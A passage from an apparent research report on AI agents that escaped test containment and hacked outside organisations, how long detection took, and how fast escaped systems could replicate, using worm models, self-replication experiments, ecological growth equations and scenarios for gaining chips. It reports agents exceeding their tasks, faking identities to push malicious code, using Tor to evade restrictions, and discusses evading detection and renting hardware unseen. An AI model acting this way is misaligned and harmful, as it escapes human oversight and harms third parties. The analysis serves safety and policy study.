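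Less is known about the incidents at Meta and Google. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August and that a configuration error caused it. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had released in July. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full account after its investigation. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, according to a news report that Willison (2026) quotes.

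The testing company Irregular had helped with the tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google, so some of the same mistakes may have contributed to all of these incidents. They are therefore weaker evidence of a problem across the industry than three unrelated failures would be.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in its *Incident Report* a hacking test in which staff deliberately gave agents internet access, so nothing escaped. But in 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. The agent also left accounts and messages online, which later agents found and used.

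AISI's security team received an alert on the morning of 28 July, about three days after the activity began, and stopped every run within an hour. The agent had triggered the alert by using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to try to avoid restrictions.

### Was action faster than notice?

The table gives the delays as far as the organisations have made them public. The OpenAI incident has two rows because the victim and the developer noticed at different times.

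| Incident | When the agents acted | Time until somebody noticed | Time from notice to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as victim | From 11 July | At most about two and a half days | About three days |
| OpenAI, as developer | On the internet from 8 July | Eleven and a half days to the alarm that led to the discovery | Two days |
| Anthropic, first three break-ins | Earliest in April | About three months for the earliest | Six days |
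| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January | About seven months | At most about six weeks |
| Anthropic, false police tip | July | About two months, including the time to tell the police | Not known; public on 9 October |
| Meta | Not known | Not known | Not known; public on 5 August |
| Google | May | Not known | Not known; public in September |
| AISI (no escape) | From 25 July | About three days | Seven days |

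In every case with known dates, the agents acted faster than people detected them. The agents at Hugging Face went from running commands on a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Even the fastest detection in the table took days. Claude's longest run involved 34 hours of work and ended many weeks before anyone at Anthropic read the record of it.

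Stopping the agents usually took much less time than noticing them. AISI needed an hour, and OpenAI began halting its tests on the day of the alarm. Much of the delay came from people who had evidence but did not see what it meant. OpenAI's staff knew about the notes in May and again in June. At Hugging Face, several security systems raised signals during the attack, but according to noze, nobody connected them at the time. The agents broke in on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach someone within minutes on any day.

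Better monitoring could have stopped the agents in time. They got their first internal data almost 19 hours after their first working logins, and could run commands eleven and a half hours after that. If Hugging Face had responded within an hour of the first leak, as AISI did after its alert, the agents would probably not have got much further. OpenAI says that its new system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company built it knowing what had happened, so this is an optimistic test. Staff must also act on alerts, which they did not do in June. OpenAI now tells them to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

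AI can also speed up the defence. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the attackers' log and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI that it ran on its own machines.

The delays in the table are more likely to be too short than too long, because the public record leaves out escapes that nobody has noticed, which would have the longest delays. The agents in these cases also made little effort to hide from people, with the partial exception of the one at AISI. However, the delays may be too long to represent AI systems in everyday use, because most of these incidents happened in tests that people believed were sealed off, and nobody was watching closely.

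Where the dates are known, public disclosure usually came within a week of discovery. One company's disclosure can also lead another to discover its own cases sooner. Anthropic found its first three cases within three days of OpenAI's admission, although the earliest had been in its records for about three months. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have taken much longer to look. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal rules on containment and disclosure in tests of advanced models, so that future warnings would not depend on a company's willingness to disclose.

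## How fast could copies of an AI system multiply?

Computer worms are still the best-measured precedent for how fast an escaped AI system could multiply, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face never copied their own weights. Worms are far simpler than AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to the spread of both.

### An equation for worms

In July 2001, a worm called Code Red attacked web servers that ran Microsoft software. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described its spread with one equation:

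da/dt = K · a · (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and K is the number of new machines that each infected machine infects per hour at the start. Growth is proportional to a because every infected machine spreads the worm. It is also proportional to 1 − a because, as the worm spreads, more of its hits land on machines that are already infected. When half of the vulnerable machines are infected, half of the hits on vulnerable machines produce no new infection.

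While a is small, the number of infected machines grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/K hours. Later the growth levels off. This S-shaped pattern, called logistic growth, also describes simple epidemics. Staniford and colleagues found that the equation fitted Code Red's spread well with K at 1.8. At that rate, a worm would go from infecting 1% of the vulnerable machines to 99% in about five hours.

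The model assumes that the worm picks its targets at random, that all infected machines attack equally fast, and that nobody repairs anything. The last assumption is reasonable for a few hours but not for weeks. When Code Red became active again on 1 August, K, the worm's initial growth rate, was only about 0.7, apparently because owners had since fixed more than half of the machines. A worm that searches at random also spreads more slowly when suitable machines are rare, and few machines today have the chips to run a capable AI model.

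### Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya

The fastest worm on record, Slammer, began to spread on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Slammer reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. Infections by the earlier worm Code Red had doubled about every 37 minutes. These doubling times are approximate, since the paper's estimated infection rates imply shorter ones, about 6 seconds for Slammer and 23 minutes for Code Red.

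Slammer was so fast because the whole worm fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes. It could send itself to one address after another, whereas Code Red had to contact each machine and wait for a reply before sending itself. After about three minutes, Slammer was trying 55 million addresses a second, and its traffic had begun to clog the networks it was spreading through.

Many sites blocked this traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected nearly every vulnerable machine. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Slammer carried no destructive code, yet the congestion it caused disrupted flights and cash machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a journal article by the same team, adds that the worm knocked out data-entry terminals for emergency calls in Bellevue, Washington.

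Two worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did far more damage. Both used attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that WannaCry infected about 230,000 systems and cost about $1 billion. It estimates that NotPetya infected about 670,000 and cost about $10 billion, although its detailed discussion of the damage gives a range of $3–10 billion.

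WannaCry stopped after seven hours because its makers accidentally included a kill switch. NotPetya's makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, where about three quarters of the infections occurred, but it still caused severe harm elsewhere. So the main limits on both worms came from the people who wrote them. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion.

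Major worms have also become rarer. Thirteen of the 17 on Halstead and Righetti's list appeared before 2005. Better email filters and automatic updates made worms much harder to write, so spreading is probably harder on today's internet than it was when Slammer appeared. AI could undo some of this progress by helping less skilled attackers find serious flaws.

### Copying a terabyte

An AI system that copies its weights to another machine has to send far more data than a computer worm does. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending it over a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

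Going from one machine to 10,000 takes 13.3 doublings. If every machine sends one complete copy per round, the terabyte model would take about 30 hours to reach 10,000 machines, compared with less than two minutes at Slammer's pace. The table adds Code Red and a smaller model of 119 gigabytes, the size of one researchers have used in copying experiments.

| What spreads | Size | Time to double | Time from 1 to 10,000 machines |
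|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 404 bytes | 8.5 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Code Red | About 4 kilobytes | 37 minutes | 8 hours |
| Smaller AI model, transfer time only | 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Large AI model, transfer time only | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 30 hours |

The figures for AI models include only the transfer, while the worms' figures come from real outbreaks and include the time they spent looking for victims. Comparing them misleadingly makes the smaller model appear to spread faster than Code Red, even though it is about 30 million times as large. Besides completing the transfer, an escaped system would have to find each machine, gain control of it, install software and load the model. Some attempts would fail, and defenders would remove some copies.

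The estimate also leaves out factors that would speed up the spread. At 100 gigabits per second, a speed found inside data centres, the terabyte would take 80 seconds to send. A machine could also start passing on the first part of the file before the rest arrives. If the model is open-weight, new machines can download it from a public website instead of from another copy. Thirty hours is therefore neither a minimum nor a forecast, but it shows that file size alone would not keep an AI system from spreading within days.

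### Copying experiments

Researchers have tested whether AI agents can carry out these steps. In early experiments, the agent had access to the target computer from the start. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes one such experiment, in which an open-weight model copied itself in 70% of trials.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) from the safety organisation Palisade Research told agents to break into a server, copy a model onto it and check that the copy answered questions. They deliberately made the servers weak, giving each one an easily exploited flaw and no defensive software. Each server also had the chips needed to run the model, and the agent had its address.

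Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Success rates ranged from 0% to 81% depending on the model, excluding runs in which the model refused. The rate for Anthropic's models rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. The best open-weight model also reached 33%.

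Claude's 81% success rate is less alarming than it looks because it applies only to the first copy. Claude had no access to its own weights, so it installed an open-weight model called Qwen instead. Qwen would have had to make the next copy, and it succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts on the same server, and in 9% and 6% on two later sets of targets.

Air and colleagues also tested a chain of copies. They gave a smaller version of Qwen one instruction on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, when they stopped the experiment. This shows that a copy can make further copies, but each one copied itself at most once. If every copy had kept copying itself at the same pace, there would have been eight machines after three rounds instead of four. Complete chains may also be uncommon. With a one-in-three chance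 of success at each step, only one chain in 27 would get through all three.

Failures slow a growing population less than they slow a chain, because the other copies can keep replicating. If each copy tried once an hour and a third of the attempts succeeded, the population would grow by a third every hour and pass 10,000 in about 32 hours. This again assumes an endless supply of easy targets, which is the least realistic part of the experiment. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable, vulnerable servers.

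*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experiment somewhat closer to real conditions. The researchers built a worm around an open-weight model that fits on a single chip and released it on a closed network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. They had given the machines common, known flaws, but the worm had to work out how to get into each one. In 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run and went through up to seven generations of copies.

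Most of these machines lacked a chip that could run the model, so the copies on them sent their questions to copies on machines that had one. A single model could therefore direct attacks from many computers. This makes it easier for the system to spread widely, but defenders who find the few machines with suitable chips can disable many copies at once.

The worm also spread much more slowly than the transfer times suggest. It went from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling every 38 hours on average. At that rate, it would take three weeks to reach 10,000. It probably spread faster early on, because it was running out of machines to infect by the end. Still, the two experiments suggest that an AI worm would spend much more of its time finding ways into machines than copying files.

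Guan and colleagues found that the AI worm, unlike older worms, could learn to exploit new flaws by reading published warnings. It exploited three flaws that became public only after its model was trained. WannaCry could exploit only the flaws its makers had programmed it to use, so owners could protect themselves by installing one set of fixes. Fixing one flaw would not stop the AI worm, because it could exploit others.

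### How much work the chips can do

The developer has by far the most chips to run copies on. Chan and colleagues estimate how large an AI workforce those chips could support by counting tokens, the short words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's hardware could do the work of about 20 million researchers.

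The estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction in tokens per working day, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. It also assumes that AI able to match top researchers would cost no more to run than today's models. A larger model, or one that reasons for longer, could make the workforce much smaller.

The 20 million figure is the number of researchers whose work the agents could match, not the number of agents running. An agent running nonstop at 50 tokens a second would produce 4.3 million tokens a day, or almost nine researchers' daily work. About 2.3 million such agents could therefore do the work of all 20 million researchers.

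The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, which estimated in October 2025 that the company could deploy 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Much of the uncertainty is about how many tokens equal a day of human work. A conversion based on the speed at which people think in words gives 80 million workers, while one based on the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for METR's test tasks gives between 2.4 and 24 million.

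An escaped system would have a small fraction of this hardware. The table shows what it could do with one thousandth of it. Chips are counted in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| | One leading developer | One thousandth of that |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for running models, Epoch AI's estimate | 480,000 | 480 |
| Equivalent workers, Epoch AI | 7 million | 7,000 |
| Equivalent researchers, Chan and colleagues | 20 million | 20,000 |
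| Range given by Chan and colleagues | 2 million to 200 million | 2,000 to 200,000 |

If the system were as good as an expert, even one thousandth as many copies as the developer can run would be a workforce larger than the research staff of any AI company. The developer could still put a thousand times as many agents to work on finding those copies.

The cost of renting chips would be a fairly small obstacle for a capable system. Air and colleagues put the price of two H100s at $5–8 an hour, so 480 H100s would cost about $1,200–1,900 an hour, or $10–17 million a year. Spread over 20,000 researcher-equivalents, that is around $2 a day each. A system that could do expert work would need to sell very little of it to cover the rent. A weaker system might have trouble earning enough, and either kind would need a way to get paid and rent chips without being detected.

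The supply of chips is a harder limit. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them, and more like 16 with the extra memory needed to run the model. The 480 chips would hold 30 copies, each of which could serve many agents at once. At 2.2 hours per doubling, the system could make those 30 copies in about 11 hours. After that, faster copying would not help, because no chips would be left to run more copies.

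By the same calculation, running a terabyte model on all 10,000 machines in the earlier example would take 160,000 chips, a third of what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had for running all its models. A system probably could not take over that many chips within 30 hours without anyone noticing.

This limit affects smaller models much less. The version of Qwen that spread across three continents runs on one older chip, which costs $1–2 an hour to rent. A system therefore faces a trade-off between how fast it can multiply and how capable each copy is. Better software eases this trade-off, since each generation of small models can do more than the last.

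### Copies gained and copies lost

A population of AI agents grows only if it gains copies faster than it loses them. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt an equation from ecology to describe this:

τ · dN/dt = N · (κq − μ)

N is the number of active agents, and τ is the average time an attempt to add more agents takes. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and each success adds κ agents on average. Over each period τ, the population also loses a share μ of its members because defenders find them, someone switches off a machine, or the money for chips runs out. The population grows if κq is larger than μ and shrinks if it is smaller.

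For the number of copies to grow, an average copy has to produce more than one successor before it disappears. The next table applies this rule to the two experiments, assuming each success adds one copy. The first column of results uses the average growth rate of Guan and colleagues' worm, about 1.8% an hour. The other two use Qwen's lowest success rate in the Palisade chain tests and its highest success rate on a first target, assuming one attempt an hour.

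| How long an average copy survives | Successors at 1.8% an hour | At 6% an hour | At 33% an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 12 hours | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4 |
| 2.5 days | 1.1 | 3.6 | 20 |
| 10 days | 4.4 | 14 | 79 |

Hugging Face took up to two and a half days to notice OpenAI's agents. The median company takes ten days to detect an intruder, according to a security report that Air and colleagues cite. All three populations of copies would grow with either detection time, although the slowest would barely grow if detection took two and a half days. If defenders found each copy within 12 hours, only the fastest population would survive.

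These rates come from networks without active defenders, so real rates would probably be lower. Copies would also be lost in groups, because an investigator who finds one can look for the same traces elsewhere, and a cloud company can search all its machines at once. In 2003, a single rule was enough to filter Slammer's traffic everywhere. Air and colleagues expect AI copies to be harder to catch this way, because the agents they tested transferred files by several methods and set up each machine differently.

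Large models are harder to replicate. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would attract attention. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence adds that a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently replicate itself, because it needs too much hardware. Such transfers would stand out less at companies that work with AI, where people move files of this size every day. Those companies also own many of the chips that could run the copies.

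Crawley and Tanaka focus mainly on agents that work together. If larger groups are more likely to succeed at breaking into computers, there may be a critical size below which a population dies out and above which it grows. For example, suppose each success doubles the group, and the group loses 10% of its members in the time an attempt takes. A group of ten that succeeds 5% of the time will shrink by about 5% per attempt on average. A group of a thousand agents that are individually no more capable, but succeed 15% of the time because they cooperate, will grow by about 5%.

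Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found that goldfish survive longer in groups. If the effect applies to AI, developers could test a few agents and wrongly conclude that thousands would be harmless. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want them to test gradually larger groups in closed environments and to repeat the tests for each new model.

Their theory contains no measurements of real agents, so nobody knows where the critical size lies or whether there is one. OpenAI's agents achieved more together in July than most could have alone, but they weren't trying to multiply. The theory also leaves out chip shortages, and its basic form assumes that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Chip shortages and easier detection would both slow growth just when cooperation was making the group more successful.

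### Four ways an escaped system could grow

In May 2023, years before agents could do any of this, scientists at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described a scenario they called self-proliferation. Pan, Dai and colleagues summarise it as a loop in which an AI system earns money, buys resources, copies itself and improves itself, and the larger group of agents then earns more money. In 2024, METR analysed what it called rogue replication, in which agents that no one controls gather resources and avoid shutdown.

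AI companies at first took a model's ability to replicate itself seriously, but later gave it less weight. Anthropic's safety policy originally required stricter safeguards for a model that could replicate on its own. Air and colleagues report that the company reduced this requirement to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed replication from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI also stopped making model releases depend on replication ability. Meanwhile, success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though the institute reported no case in which a model tried to replicate without being told to.

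Later scenarios differ mostly in where the extra agents run:

| How the system grows | Where the new agents run | What limits the pace | Who can shut it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| It starts hidden agents inside the company that built it | The developer's chips | How many agents it can hide | The developer |
| It uses stolen access keys to run more agents | The chips of whichever company hosts the model | How many keys it can find and how soon their owners notice | The host, by cancelling the keys |
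| It earns or steals money and rents computers | Cloud companies' chips | Income and the chips available to rent | A fairly small number of cloud companies |
| It breaks into other people's machines | Any vulnerable machine with suitable chips | How fast it can find and enter such machines | Each owner separately |

Cotra's scenario of a hidden group inside an AI company belongs in the first row, and the self-proliferation loop belongs mostly in the third. Crawley and Tanaka consider stolen keys and hacked machines, and they count a group as growing when it recruits AI agents that are already running elsewhere.

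The methods near the top of the table can be much faster than those near the bottom because the weights are already loaded, so nobody has to transfer a terabyte of data. A host can start a new agent in seconds, but it can also stop all of its agents about as quickly once it knows which ones to stop. Copies on hacked machines take longer to set up and run on worse hardware, but no single party can shut them all down. Air and colleagues stress this last point, which is the best reason to take even slow replication seriously.

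Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI takes over poorly defended computers, is an extreme version of the last row. It fits today's evidence poorly, because most of those computers could not run a leading model. It would become more plausible if an AI found a way to run well on ordinary machines, or if it used them only to carry out instructions from a few copies on better hardware, as Guan and colleagues' worm did.

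A person could also release such a system on purpose, which would remove several obstacles. The person could choose a small open-weight model, supply the first chips and pick the targets. Watkins considers criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks a more realistic near-term danger than a leading model roaming the internet by itself. A leading model would first have to get its own weights out. It could instead install a smaller open-weight model, as Claude did in the Palisade experiment, but the copies would then be weaker than the leading model.

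An escaped system might also switch methods. It could run many agents on stolen keys for a few hours and use them to set up copies on separate hardware before the host noticed. Cancelling the keys after that would not stop the copies, so the developer's response in those first hours would matter more than anything it did later.

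## How soon would others have the same capability?

A capable AI system doesn't have to copy itself to spread, because people also want it. Once a developer has shown what a system can do, other companies, governments and individuals can get the same capability in four ways, with very different delays:

| Route | What others get | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked or stolen weights | The same model | None for the thief, and days until public copies exist if someone posts the file |
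| Open release | The same model | None after the release, but the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about two to seven months |
| Training on another model's outputs | An imitation, usually weaker | A few months |
| Independent rediscovery | A different model of similar ability | Weeks among the leading companies, up to about a year for others |

Leading AI companies can reach similar capabilities within weeks of each other. In data from Epoch AI, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached scores between 155 and 157 on the Epoch Capabilities Index within two weeks of each other in February 2026. These advances are only partly independent, because the companies hire each other's staff and read the same papers. Capabilities take longer to spread beyond the leading companies. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in research on software flaws, reports that open-weight models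 could find and confirm flaws to an expert's standard about a year after the first system could.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

The best-documented leak involved LLaMA, a language model from Meta. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers and officials. The weights leaked a week later, on 3 March. Users of the online forum 4chan shared them, and others soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta's takedown requests could remove those copies but not the ones people had already saved.

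*Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (Willison, 2023) records LLaMA's spread to small devices. By 11 March, somebody had the smallest LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, at ten seconds per token. It ran on a phone at 26 seconds per token on 13 March, and on an older phone at one second per token on 14 March.

Also on 13 March, a team at Stanford University released Alpaca, a model derived from LLaMA. LLaMA could continue a piece of text but was bad at following instructions. The Stanford team paid OpenAI about $500 to have one of its models write 52,000 examples of instructions and good responses. The team then trained the smallest LLaMA on them for three hours, which cost less than $100. In early tests with human judges, Alpaca did about as well as OpenAI's text-davinci-003, released three and a half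 months earlier.

Stanford researchers released a useful derived model ten days after the leak, but they may not have needed the leak, since they were the kind of people Meta had meant to give the weights to. The leak clearly allowed people outside that group to experiment too. In July, less than five months after the limited release, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor for anyone to download.

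LLaMA was also unusually easy to spread. The compressed version of the smallest model was only 4 gigabytes, and according to *Runaway LLaMA*, one user ran the largest version on a single data-centre chip. A leading model today would reach hobbyists about as quickly, but hardly any of them could run it.

### A gap of four months

Most people who want a strong model without its developer's controls wait for an open release. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier estimate, covering 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

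For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. It counts an open model as having caught up if there is at least a 5% chance that it is the better one. The average gap is four months by that test, and six if the open model has to have the higher score. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That is more than GPT-5 scored the previous August (150.0) but less than Gemini 3 Pro scored in November (153.5). The scores alone put Kimi at least five months behind, but all three have wide margins of error, so the 5% test can give a shorter gap.

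The gap in points also suggests the longer figure. Open-weight models were 8 points behind the best models on average, and the best models have recently gained 14 points a year, so they take almost seven months to gain 8 points.

Epoch AI gives two more reasons the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising the public scores. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a gap measured from the release date misses those three months.

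Several groups have measured the gap since then. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and an October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* both cover hacking ability. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, based on METR's time horizons. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the engineer Sebastian Raschka compares each open-weight model, on its release day, with the first closed model to score at least as well.

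| What was compared | When | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Time horizons (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity benchmarks, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release day (Raschka) | Late 2026 | 64 days |
| General ability, Amazon's Ergo on its release day (Raschka) | December 2026 | 175 days |

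Raschka's 64-day gap is the shortest partly because it was measured at a new release, when an open model is least behind. By 3 December, there was still no better open-weight model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's score was already 93 days old. The hacking figures, which matter most after a barrier fails, are at the longer end, although AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Mozilla also calculated that the time horizons of open-weight models double every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up about eleven months after September 2026. That seems unlikely. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. The gap may also be about to widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months,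 because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and their developers are losing access to both American chips and the outputs of American models.

### Learning from another model's answers

Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, as the Alpaca team did, is called distillation. Many people in the industry believe it explains much of China's recent progress, though several Chinese companies deny this. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that model "somewhat distilled" and guessed that it was six months behind overall, and further behind in the main stage of training than in the later refinements. If he is right, distillation transfers the gains from later refinements more readily than it transfers underlying ability.

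An imitator can distil a stronger model by buying its answers, without breaking into the developer's systems. This works only while the model is on sale, and the developer can make it harder. Anthropic described new defences in October 2026, and companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which is some of the most useful training material. Nobody outside the Chinese companies can say how many months distillation saves them, so the gap measurements combine its effects with those of independent research.

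### The falling price of a given capability

Some people who cannot afford to run a powerful model now will be able to run an equally good one later. In March 2025, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

The fastest of these rates probably can't last long. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that the price of GPT-4-like performance fell from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in three years. That is a 50-fold drop, but only about 3.7-fold a year, well below the bottom of the earlier range, possibly because prices fall fastest soon after a capability appears, when there is the most waste to remove.

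A task that costs $1 million today would cost about $74,000 in two years if the cost fell 3.7-fold a year, and about $12,000 if it fell 9-fold a year. The cost of hacking tasks has recently fallen at closer to the faster rate. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task at list prices for Claude Opus 4.5, and would have paid $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later.

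The hardware requirement falls too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models' performance within a year or less. Usually someone trains a smaller model that can do the same things, rather than shrinking the original file that much. Keeping one set of weights secret therefore delays the spread of a capability to ordinary computers by about a year at most, unless it also stops others from making comparable models. However, benchmarks may overstate the small models' abilities, and these models are probably further behind at long, complicated tasks.

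### Withdrawing a hosted model

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still cut off all users, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which was days old. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. According to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, the company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide.

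Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations on 26 June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new safeguard that passes suspicious requests to an older model. The 19-day shutdown could hardly have given Chinese developers much time to catch up, because Anthropic's researchers kept working throughout and nobody could train on the outputs of a model that was switched off. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) mentions critics who thought it had given them time to do so.

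If the weights of Fable 5 had leaked on 11 June, the order would have stopped Anthropic's paying customers from using the model, but not people who had the leaked file.

### What slows down the holder of stolen weights

Hardware is the first obstacle. The weights of Kimi K3, the largest open model when it came out, are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's listed setup for serving it uses at least 64 specialised chips. Mozilla says most people who have the model can't run it. People with less hardware have to use weaker models. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader on a general index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

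At the H100 rental prices that Air and colleagues quote, 64 chips cost between $1.4 million and $2.2 million a year. That would stop most individuals, but it is a small obstacle for an organisation such as a government or a successful ransomware gang, which could also rent the chips for a week instead of a year.

Skill is a second obstacle, though the evidence for it comes from legitimate users. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that 51% of developers who use open models get them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla attributes the gap more to tooling and trust than to the models. A thief might have more trouble with tooling, since a stolen file comes without the developer's software or instructions, but would care much less about trust.

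Governments can also restrict chips. For years, Chinese companies that could not import the best Nvidia chips rented time on them in other Asian countries. A US rule blocked much of this on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware relays reports that Z.AI has already postponed releases for lack of chips, and that data centres in the region now have capacity they can't rent out. DeepSeek is trying to avoid the problem by moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

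Such controls slow the training of the next model much more than the use of a stolen one. Training takes tens of thousands of chips for months, and that many are hard to hide, while 64 chips would be easy to miss in a large data centre. A state that stole an automated researcher could still lose most of the benefit if it were short of chips, because its own research loop would run much more slowly.

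### Attackers, defenders and rivals

People who agree on how fast AI capabilities spread still disagree about whether this makes the world more dangerous. Pessimists think it gives defenders very little time. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners so they could find and repair flaws in important software first. Z.AI released the open-weight GLM-5.3 only four months later. *SoK* reports that in one comparison, an open-weight model could not be distinguished from a restricted one after four months, although benchmarks put the gap at eight months.

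Epoch AI then showed that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before the update reaches users. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that attackers also adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week.

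On an optimistic reading, defenders need these models at least as much as attackers do. When leading American models refused to analyse the July attack, Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which according to Geo News (2026) also kept the attackers' data and any stolen credentials on the company's own systems. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf concluded that defenders need nearly the best tools "within hours or even minutes" and cannot wait for a company to approve their application.

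Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had reason to draw this lesson. An American company could have met the same need by approving trusted defenders before an attack. But the case shows that an open model can be good enough to help investigate an attack by a more advanced, unreleased one.

Fast spread also makes it harder for one company or state to dominate the rest. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think the others. They fear that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who expected this might strike first. Both dangers shrink if others get the same capability soon after the leader.

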